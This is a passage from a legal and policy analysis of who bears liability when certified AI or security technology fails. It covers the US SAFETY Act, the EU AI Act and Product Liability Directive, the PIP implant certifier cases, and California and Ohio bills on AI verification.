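The SAFETY Act creates a federal claim "only for claims for injuries that are proximately caused by sellers". It does not expressly make buyers immune, but DHS concluded from this wording that victims can sue only sellers. Under the *Litigation management* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a claim over how the technology performed in an act of terrorism "may not be brought against the buyers, the buyers' contractors, or downstream users".

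DHS was worried about indirect lawsuits. If victims could sue a stadium because its scanner missed a bomb, the stadium would try to recover the money from the scanner's maker, which would then face the litigation that Congress wanted to limit. This reasoning makes sense if the scanner was at fault, but it is less convincing if the stadium put it at the wrong gate, because the stadium would then have little or no claim against the maker.

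The statute also requires the seller's insurance to protect customers "to the extent of their potential liability" for using or operating the technology, which suggests that customers can be liable. Companies told DHS that this coverage was pointless, since only the seller could be sued, and that insurers didn't offer it. DHS agreed not to require it. A court might read the statute differently, and since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

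If DHS is right, the buyer's protection hardly depends on how the buyer uses the technology. DHS says that changes an end-user makes after the sale can't remove protection from the seller or others the approval covers. It also says it doesn't generally intend to attach conditions to its approvals. By contrast, a British user who tampers with a self-driving car can lose their immunity.

### If the Secretary makes no determination

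The Act defines an act of terrorism as one that the Secretary "determines" is unlawful, causes harm in the United States (or to certain American aircraft and ships elsewhere), and involves weapons or other methods intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. The definition doesn't mention a political motive, so a school shooting could qualify. The Act sets no deadline for the Secretary to decide. Without a determination, on DHS's reading, victims can sue the seller, the buyer and anyone else under ordinary state law, and the cap doesn't apply.

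Businesses have already had trouble with a similar trigger in a different law. Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, the Treasury decides whether to certify an attack, and it never certified the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023) quotes a complaint from RIMS, an association of risk managers, that businesses with terrorism cover couldn't collect because their policies typically required a certified act. The Treasury had looked into the bombing and decided not to start a formal review, but it didn't tell the public.

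### MGM's lawsuits against shooting victims

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in a 32nd-floor suite at the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas fired into the crowd at a music festival, killing 58 people and injuring more than 850. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the festival venue. Thousands of people sued or threatened to sue the company, accusing the hotel of inadequate security.

In July 2018, MGM preemptively sued many victims of the Las Vegas shooting, asking federal judges to declare that it owed them nothing. The lawsuits named more than 800 defendants in California and more than 200 in Nevada, according to MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018). MGM had hired Contemporary Services Corporation to provide security at the festival, and DHS had approved that company's services under the SAFETY Act. *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting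 Litigation*, an account by MGM's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson, explains that MGM presented itself as a buyer of approved technology, which meant that victims could sue only the security company.

The Secretary had not determined that the shooting was an act of terrorism. MGM argued that a court could decide this instead (Pashkoff, 2018, *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*). DHS responded in a notice on its website that this authority belonged to the Secretary, who was still reviewing the matter. The statute's wording favours DHS, since it defines an act of terrorism by what the Secretary determines.

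MGM had a second problem. It had hired the approved company to guard the festival, but the gunman was in the hotel. DHS's rule covers claims about whether the approved technology performed, and a claim that hotel staff should have noticed a guest bringing in an arsenal is not obviously that kind of claim. Brian Finch, a Washington lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*, called the dispute the first test of the Act and thought MGM was drawing "far too broad of a circle" around what the Act covers.

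No court ruled on either point. In October 2019, before the two sides had exchanged evidence, MGM agreed to pay between $735 million and $800 million, depending on how many victims took part. It had dropped its own lawsuits by June 2020 (Hanson, 2020, *MGM Resorts Drops Suits Over Liability For Mass Shooting*). A Nevada judge then approved the full $800 million. MGM's share was $49 million, with insurers paying the other $751 million, according to JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020). MGM admitted no liability. The lawyers who followed the case for JD Supra knew of no other lawsuit up to then where anyone had used SAFETY Act approval as a defence.

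The threat of immunity may have helped MGM negotiate a lower settlement, but outsiders can't tell. If MGM had won, the victims would have had to seek compensation from a security company whose liability was capped at the amount of insurance it was required to carry. They might also have struggled to show that the company's guards, who were down at the festival, had caused their injuries.

### Evolv's scanners

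Schools and stadiums now buy AI weapons detection from companies that advertise SAFETY Act approval. One of the largest, Evolv, sells a scanner called Express that people walk through without emptying their pockets. DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists Express as approved from March 29, 2022, until the end of March 2027. DHS describes it as a "non-conventional Walk-Through Metal Detector". In May 2026, DHS also designated eXpedite, Evolv's X-ray system, which searches bags without a human operator interpreting the images. Evolv (2026) describes both products as designated, which is the lower level of approval.

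In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, filed a complaint alleging that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims about how well Express detects weapons and ignores harmless belongings. According to Inside Global Tech, the complaint also covered Evolv's claims that the scanner was more accurate and cost-effective than traditional metal detectors. Evolv denied wrongdoing but agreed to a proposed court order banning such claims. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the order also required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. DHS had approved the scanner days before that period began.

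The two agencies didn't necessarily disagree. DHS had to decide whether the scanner was useful enough against terrorism to deserve legal protection, while the FTC examined what Evolv told its customers. A scanner can be useful without being as good as its advertising. DHS hadn't vouched for Evolv's advertising, so a school that took DHS's approval as support for it would have been mistaken.

### Omnilert and the Antioch High School shooting

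Omnilert's Gun Detect software looks for firearms in video from a building's existing security cameras. People trained by Omnilert check each alert. In 2023, the Nashville school board approved a contract for the system, worth about $1 million according to NDTV.

On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded other students and then killed himself. The cafeteria had a camera connected to Omnilert, but the system raised no alarm before the shooting began. A school district spokesperson said the gunman hadn't been close enough to a camera for an accurate reading. Days later, NewsChannel 5 reports, the district installed Evolv scanners at the school, and it later approved weapons detection for all its high schools.

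DHS approved Gun Detect on March 21, 2025, two months after the shooting. Omnilert (2025) announced that it had received full designation. Its chief executive said that customers no longer had to be "distracted by safety or liability concerns", because the product "eliminates third-party liability". This greatly overstates the Act, which protects a school only if the Secretary determines that an attack was terrorism. Even then, Omnilert remains liable up to the cap. A competitor, ZeroEyes, has also promoted its designation as liability protection for customers, according to Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*.

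The Antioch shooting led to lawsuits against both the buyer and the seller of the detection system. Escalante's parents sued the school district and the city in the summer of 2025. Nashville Scene reports that they based their negligence claim on the gunman's history of violent behaviour and the system's failure. They asked for up to $700,000, and by March 2026 the school board had approved a $300,000 settlement (Hoodline's *Nashville School Board Signs Off On $300K Payout In Antioch Cafeteria Killing* (2026)).

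Antonyous Henin, a student who was shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and its installer, System Integrations, in a Tennessee state court on May 1, 2026. Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), published in September, treats the case as still undecided. Henin says that Omnilert's design was defective, that its marketing was misleading, and that it failed to warn schools how much the system depended on lighting, camera placement and distance from the weapon. He accuses the installer of setting up the cameras carelessly.

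The SAFETY Act has had no visible effect on either lawsuit. There is no sign that the Secretary has determined that the shooting was an act of terrorism, or that any defendant has invoked the Act. Timing would also be a problem for Omnilert. DHS can backdate a designation to cover equipment customers had already installed, but it is doubtful whether backdating could change the law for a shooting that had already happened.

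If another shooting took place at the school today and the Secretary called it terrorism, the designation could greatly restrict lawsuits over the detection system. A student in Henin's position would have to sue in federal court. He could not sue the installer or ask for triple damages, as Henin has done under Tennessee's consumer protection law, and Omnilert would owe no more than its required insurance. Parents could not sue the school over the system's failure. They could probably still sue it for ignoring a student's violent history, because that claim does not depend on how the technology performed.

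### Approving a product or a site

Congress had a reasonable aim, because one attack can injure thousands of people and a small company might well refuse to sell a useful detector if a single miss could bankrupt it. The Act also leaves victims with one defendant, the seller, which is supposed to carry insurance. But victims still have to prove their case against the seller, unlike a British motorcyclist hit by a self-driving car, and the insurance may not be enough for everyone. If the seller has Certification as well as designation, the contractor defence may defeat the victims' strongest claims.

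Protecting the buyer is harder to justify. How well Gun Detect works depends on where the cameras are and how clear their images are, which varies from school to school. Omnilert can test its software on many hours of video, but someone still has to walk through the school itself with a replica gun and see whether the alarm goes off. The school can do that or require the installer to. Under DHS's rule, neither would be liable after a terrorist attack for skipping the test.

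So far the Act has probably done little to make buyers less careful, since no sensible buyer could count on a determination by the Secretary. MGM didn't get one, and the Nashville school board paid a settlement under ordinary law. Schools also have much stronger reasons than liability to want a working alarm. The greater danger may be that buyers believe the marketing and think they have protection when they don't.

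Under the Act, DHS can already approve a site's whole security programme as well as the products in it. In 2025 it approved the programme at the Baltimore Ravens' stadium, including the visitor screening, emergency plans, equipment and trained staff. The team counts as the seller of that programme, so victims of an attack could still sue it for damages up to the cap. Approving the whole programme suits a deployer better than approving only the products, since DHS has to consider how the equipment and staff work together at that site. The equivalent for the hospital with the chest-scan program would be a certificate that also covered how long its radiologists have for each scan.

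Few schools are likely to apply. Companies complained to DHS that only large firms could afford the paperwork. DHS has since simplified it, but Omnilert said its application took several years.

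## European conformity marking and the duties that stay with the deployer

The European Union gives buyers of certified AI much less legal protection than the SAFETY Act does. Under its 2024 AI Act, the developer of a high-risk AI system must show that the system meets safety requirements before selling it. The developer then puts a CE mark on it and can sell it anywhere in the EU. A hospital that buys a marked system gets no immunity and has duties of its own. If the system injures someone, the developer may have to pay even if it took every care, while the hospital's liability falls under ordinary negligence law.

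### How an AI system gets its CE mark

An AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do, or because it has a use that the Act lists as sensitive, such as biometric identification, education, hiring or law enforcement.

For most of the listed uses, the developer checks its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for biometric systems, which developers can check themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation (usually a private company) that a member state has authorised to assess products. The developer chooses and pays the notified body. For AI in products such as medical devices, the developer follows the procedure for that product, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements.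 In Europe, the chest-scan program would almost certainly need a notified body, because it is a medical device that helps doctors make diagnoses.

An employer who points to the CE mark on a hiring program may be relying only on the developer's own assessment. Buyers can tell whether a notified body was involved, because its identification number would appear beside the mark.

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a full assessment by a notified body covers the technical documentation and the company's quality management system, which is its procedures for designing, developing and testing AI. The notified body must also keep checking that the company follows those procedures. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) argue that these continuing checks are essential, because a system can change as it learns and a single inspection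 can't predict everything an opaque model will do. Developers that assess themselves have to check their quality system only once. The argument seems right, though Jacobs and colleagues have a professional interest in outside checks because they work for Germany's accreditation body, which supervises private assessors.

They also found a gap for custom-made medical software. Most of it needs no outside check, even if an error could kill a patient, so it falls outside the high-risk category. They objected that notified bodies assessing AI in ordinary products did not always have to examine the developer's quality system. A week after their article appeared, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, which requires that examination and continued surveillance.

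Developers can make either kind of assessment easier by following harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers.

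The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and human oversight. The first to appear, described in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's citation in the Official Journal to October 14, 2026. A company could follow this standard fully and still sell a program that misses many tumours. The presumption also concerns only whether the developer met the Act's requirements, and does not require a court to presume that a hospital used the program carefully.

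### What the deployer must still do

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The hospital must use the program according to its instructions and assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data suits the program's purpose. It must monitor how the program performs. If the hospital has reason to think using the program as instructed may endanger people, it must stop using the program and tell the developer or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately, starting with the developer.

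These duties cover much that the certificate left out. The agency that certified the chest-scan program never examined the hospital's scanner, but Article 26 would require the hospital to respond if it found that the program missed more tumours on the hospital's own scans.

It is less clear whether Article 26 forbids eleven-second readings. The "necessary support" for a radiologist could include enough time, but the Act sets no minimum. It also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the developer specified. A hospital might argue that this freedom covers its radiologists' workload. That argument would be weak if the instructions required radiologists to read every scan independently, because the freedom to arrange those readings doesn't include skipping them.

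Much therefore depends on the developer's instructions. As with American device labels, strict instructions can protect developers even when hospitals ignore them, so developers might demand more checking than a busy hospital could do. The Act limits this tactic somewhat by requiring developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must also enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias. But the experiments described earlier suggest that awareness alone won't prevent misses like the radiologist's.

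Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. In the invented case, another doctor found the tumour after eight months. By then, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months might have deleted the best evidence of how the radiologist had used the program. A suitable period for software that looks for cancer should probably be much longer.

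Authorities can fine a deployer that breaks these rules, but the AI Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation. National courts may still treat a breach as evidence of negligence. In Germany, a person who breaks a law meant to protect others can be liable for the resulting harm, and the courts would have to decide whether Article 26 is such a law.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

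None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026, beginning with the listed sensitive uses. But the technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 26, to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

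Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a developer sells the first copy of a program before the relevant date and never significantly changes its design, the developer can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so a hospital using the program would not have the Article 26 duties either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A chest-scan program would still need a CE mark under the existing medical device rules. But the exemption gives developers a reason not to redesign a product, even when a redesign could make it safer.

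The Omnibus also allows the Commission to relax some requirements for AI in regulated products where the product rules already give equal protection. That power covers many of the developer's duties but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

### Strict liability for software

A different law, the European Union's Product Liability Directive, determines when a manufacturer must compensate people for injuries. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law for products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, whereas American courts have often ruled against patients on that question. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive's preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

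Manufacturers are strictly liable for the harm their defective products cause. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many AI developers are, the injured person can also claim from the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in Europe.

Only individuals can claim for their own losses, although an insurer that has paid someone can take over that person's claim. The law covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to AI agents, after JPMorgan left customers to bear losses caused by its agent. A company that sells an agent under its brand is strictly liable if the agent injures someone,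 but not if the agent loses someone's money. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring program would also usually have to claim under another law.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

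The patient with the missed tumour could use these rules to see the developer's test results, but might still lose the case. One missed tumour doesn't prove that a program is defective if the developer said it would miss 8 in 100 tumours. The claim would be much stronger if the records showed that the program performed far worse on scans from the hospital's type of scanner and the developer hadn't disclosed this.

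A CE mark gives the developer no matching presumption that its product is safe. Courts must consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, but as in American law, violating a requirement hurts the developer more than compliance helps it.

A manufacturer has a defence if it can prove that complying with legal requirements caused the defect, for instance because the law prescribed a dangerous design. Proving that the product met every rule isn't enough. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a developer that followed one would probably struggle to use this defence. Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove that defence.

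Ordinarily a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that arose after the sale. Software makers lose this defence if the defect comes from software they still control or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update.

If the program was defective and the radiologist also failed to look properly, the patient can still claim the full amount from the developer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. The developer's licence can't limit the patient's claim, but it may determine how the developer and the hospital divide the cost.

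Each country has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*, five days before the deadline, that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. An injured person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, so Austrians may have to rely on their existing law for a while.

### When a deployer becomes the manufacturer

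A deployer takes on the manufacturer's strict liability if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. If product safety law doesn't define "substantial", the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and must also increase the risk or change its nature.

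Suppose the hospital retrains the chest-scan program, without the developer's agreement, so that it also diagnoses pneumonia. If the retraining makes the program miss tumours it used to catch, the hospital could be liable as a manufacturer. It would not be liable for a defect in a part of the program that the retraining hadn't affected.

The hospital's one remaining technical argument might be that it didn't put the program into service. The directive defines that as the first use of a product that wasn't already on the market, and the hospital had bought this program from a developer that was selling it. A court could answer that the retrained program is in effect a new product. The directive also counts someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, which would help the patient.

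Under a similar rule in the AI Act, a deployer can become the "provider", the Act's name for the developer. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the relevant provisions. A substantially modified system also needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same deployer keeps using it. The developer of a system that keeps learning can avoid a new assessment by describing the expected changes in the original one.

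If the hospital used the unmodified program on children when the developer intended it for adults, that would be strong evidence of negligence, but it would not make the hospital a manufacturer under the directive.

### What remains for negligence law

The directive's list of liable businesses includes neither deployers nor certifiers. It does not affect national negligence claims, so a patient who blames the hospital has to bring a claim under national law.

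The Commission had planned to make those compensation claims easier. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a deployer had breached duties now in Article 26, by not following the instructions or not suspending the system when required, courts could also have presumed that this fault caused the AI's output.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, calls the withdrawal a mistake in a piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank. He argues that victims rarely have the logs and documents they need, and that 27 national systems create uncertainty that small companies can't absorb. He also expects large American and Chinese developers to use contracts to push liability onto the businesses that adopt their models. The new product directive addresses part of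 this criticism by giving injured people access to evidence, but only in claims over defective products.

The proposal would probably have done little for the patient with the missed tumour. Its preamble excluded harm caused by a human decision when AI had only given advice, on the ground that such cases are no harder to prove than those without AI. The research on automation bias casts doubt on that reasoning, because the advice may be the reason the human stopped looking.

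Some politicians want to bring back AI liability rules. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, spoke with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that the parliament was split over reviving such rules.

### The PIP implants and the certifier's liability

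If the manufacturer goes bankrupt and the user did nothing wrong, the certifier may be the only one left to sue. This happened to women with breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, was PIP's notified body.

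Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after the discovery that PIP was not using the approved silicone. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017). TÜV had audited PIP's quality system in eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008, but had never tested the implants or inspected PIP's business records. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone.

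Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law had required of TÜV. In an opinion summarised by the European Court of Justice (2016), the Court's adviser argued that a notified body must investigate if it learns that a device may be defective, and may be liable to patients if it fails in its duties.

In February 2017 the Court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records (European Court of Justice (2017)). But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to do whatever was necessary to meet their obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the Court recognised that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from one.

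National courts had already disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* describes a 2013 decision in which a court in Toulon held TÜV liable to French victims, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it. German courts had rejected every such claim. After the EU ruling, Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's case in June 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV had ignored warning signs. In France, an appeal court had overturned the Toulon decision, but France's highest court revived the claims in 2018. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

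In a different case in 2020, the German court accepted that a notified body could be liable to patients for breaching its duties. By then the two countries disagreed more about whether TÜV had done anything wrong than about whether a certifier can ever be liable.

There is a strong case for making careless certifiers pay damages. Surgeons had a much better excuse than the radiologist because they could not test the silicone inside a sealed implant. They and their patients had to rely on the notified body, whose client was the manufacturer. A notified body that never has to pay for poor work has a commercial reason to be lenient, although it also risks losing its reputation and its authorisation.

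Strict liability for notified bodies would go too far. A notified body earns a fee for an assessment, not the profits from the product, and it can't guarantee that it will catch every determined fraudster. Like a government agency, it might certify very little if it had to pay for every defect it missed. Negligence is a better test, provided that the law requires enough checking. Under the rules in Schmitt, TÜV could skip the invoices unless something made it suspicious, and it was unlikely to become suspicious without looking at them. The EU has since required unannounced audits of medical device makers.

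*Article 31* of the EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the developers they assess and to carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability. This suggests that lawmakers expected some claims, but the Act doesn't say when a notified body is liable to an injured person, so national courts could again disagree. Where developers assess their own systems, an injured person has no certifier to sue.

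The Product Liability Directive also lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people who can't collect damages because the liable companies are insolvent. A fund financed by manufacturers could have paid Schmitt without years of argument over what TÜV should have checked. But such a fund would give certifiers no new reason to check carefully unless it could recover its payments from the negligent ones.

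## California's verification law: from immunity to evidence

Under the EU's AI Act, developers will have to assess high-risk systems before selling them, so the EU doesn't need to reward them for it. California's law on AI verification, SB 813, leaves assessment voluntary. To encourage it, a March 2025 version of the bill would have protected everyone who built or used a certified system from most injury claims. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 only treats an audit as evidence.

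### A defence for everyone

Under the March 2025 text, California's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Each organisation would have checked that developers took "heightened care" to prevent personal injury and property damage. Certification would have been an affirmative defence. A defendant would have had to show only that the system was certified when the injury happened, and the claim would have failed unless the plaintiff alleged intentional misconduct.

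*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill, concluded that this defence would extend beyond developers to any deployer or end user, even a negligent one. The committee imagined a company that buys certified self-driving software for its fleet, notices serious safety problems, sends the vehicles out anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer. The organisation that certified the software might lose its designation, which was the only penalty the bill provided.

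The eleven seconds would not have mattered in a claim against the hospital that used the chest-scan program. Even the SAFETY Act still lets victims sue the seller, and it applies only after a terrorist attack.

The committee also thought that the defence would reward deployers for not examining the systems they used, because a company that knew of a danger might seem to have caused the harm intentionally. This is hard to reconcile with the fleet example, in which the company knew about the problems and still escaped liability. But judges might disagree about when knowingly running a risk becomes intentional misconduct, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise the company not to investigate.

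Supporters of SB 813 wanted to give companies a reason to volunteer for verification. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the bill's sponsor, Fathom, describes a market in which licensed experts compete to verify AI systems against safety goals set by the government. Companies would opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". A group of academics and civil society experts told the committee that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate it well. Fathom also had an interest in the outcome, because it hoped to become a certifier and estimated that only a handful of organisations were qualified.

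The policy analyst Dean Ball's 2025 framework for private governance proposed making certified developers immune from claims over their customers' misuse of their models. There is a reasonable case for this, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't supervise millions of users, and an injured person could still sue whoever misused it. SB 813 went much further by also protecting the people who misused a model, unless they meant to cause harm.

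The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, replied that companies didn't need a new defence. A company could already argue in court that following a certifier's good standards was reasonable care, and its victims shouldn't lose their claims if the standards were poor. A coalition of civil society groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane. The drone's developer would escape liability even if the attorney general had already begun to remove the certifier's designation.

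Industry groups opposed the bill too, although their members stood to gain immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that the bill excluded industry from the certifying organisations. TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred to rely on established standards bodies.

### A presumption for developers, then none

On April 29, 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that covered only developers, and the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0. Ordinary negligence law would still have applied to deployers and other users.

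The presumption now gave the developer little protection, because an injured person could overcome it by introducing any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. It would rarely have changed the result of a negligence case.

The bill then went to the California Senate Appropriations Committee, which warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) of potentially significant costs for the state's Department of Justice. According to Plural Policy, the committee held the bill on May 23, which stopped it for the year.

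McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a new plan in which a state commission would designate certifiers, now called independent verification organisations (IVOs). TechNet complained that this version lacked clear incentives. The complaint was fair, because developers would now seek verification mainly to impress customers. The Judiciary Committee had suggested in 2025 that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of an incentive, but nobody had tested this.

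The final wording on lawsuits came from amendments that McNerney accepted in July 2026, listed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). By then the consumer attorneys were no longer among the registered opponents. TechNet still opposed the bill, partly because it would add to a patchwork of state rules. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later dropped the commission and gave its work to the existing Government Operations Agency.

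### How the signed law treats an audit

The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applies to lawsuits alleging that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI caused harm. In these lawsuits, the fact that someone performed an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The consumer attorneys said courts could already do something close to this.

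The clause may still make some difference. The Pennsylvania judge called the scaffold's compliance with safety standards irrelevant, and a California judge would find it hard to say the same of such an audit. California judges can usually exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury, so they might still exclude a weak audit. The clause also prevents a defendant from arguing that an audit settles the case.

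Because the clause covers the use of AI, the hospital could present an audit of the chest-scan program in its own defence. Like any certificate, the audit would support the hospital's choice of program but not its eleven-second readings. The patient could use the audit too. If the auditor had reported that the program performed badly on a type of scanner the hospital owned, the report would be evidence against the hospital.

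The law defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor might therefore confirm that the developer keeps good records and tests its updates, without measuring how many tumours the program misses. Such an audit should carry little weight in a case about a missed tumour. The clause on lawsuits refers only to "an audit", so a more thorough test of the program might also count if it followed an identified standard.

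An IVO can charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Although this removes the most direct conflict of interest, a lenient IVO could still expect more repeat business than a strict one. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should instead have to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. An insurer would also have a reason to care how customers use the system, which an auditor of the developer's internal controls might never examine.

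Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, at the same time. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published six days after the signing, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

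The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs, so it may be years before a jury sees an audit under this law. Nobody has to hire an IVO, and failing to meet one of the identified standards doesn't by itself make a company liable.

### No blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, had already ruled out a different defense. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, a company might have compared its AI to an independent person whose unexpected act broke the link between the company's conduct and the injury.

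Under AB 316, an injured person who sues for negligence must still prove that the defendant was careless. The defendant can still argue that the AI didn't cause the injury, that the defendant couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly or wholly at fault.

Under the two laws together, the hospital couldn't defend itself by saying that the program made the decision. It could argue that it had chosen an audited program and that the developer had concealed a weakness. A court could test that argument by looking at what the developer disclosed and what the hospital did with the information.

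### Ohio, Minnesota and Virginia

Ohio legislators have proposed much stronger protection. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would give any defendant a presumption against liability if a licensed IVO had verified the AI system. The presumption would apply only if the injury arose from a risk that the IVO had verified and the system belonged to any market segment named in the IVO's licence. These limits improve on California's March 2025 text, because a hospital couldn't use a cybersecurity check to defend itself over a missed tumour.

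But the presumption would be very hard to overcome. *H.B. 628* (Maisva, 2026), an analysis for Ohio's legislature, explains that the injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant did one of six things and thereby caused the injury. One is intentional, wilful or reckless misconduct. The other five mostly concern the defendant's dealings with the IVO, such as misleading it, hiding a newly discovered risk, or ignoring a correction it ordered.

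Ordinary carelessness isn't on the list. Even if a jury were certain the radiologist had been careless, it would have to find for the hospital unless her conduct was reckless or one of the other grounds applied. For most deployers, this "presumption" would work almost like immunity.

An IVO could restore some of the pressure on hospitals by verifying the chest-scan program on the express condition that a radiologist reads every scan independently. A hospital that let radiologists skip those readings would then have failed a condition of the verification, which is one of the six grounds. But a developer that chooses and pays the IVO is unlikely to welcome conditions that put off customers.

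The attorney general would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if a verified system caused serious harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, though the IVO might get a chance to fix the problem first. Read literally, this rule could end an IVO's business after one missed tumour, even if the program missed no more tumours than expected. An attorney general would presumably not read it that way.

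The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists Fathom and Gillian Hadfield among the supporters who testified in March 2026. Hadfield is an academic who developed the idea of competing private regulators licensed by the government. FastDemocracy's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* lists no legislative action after the bill's referral to a House committee on February 4, 2026. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of the year.

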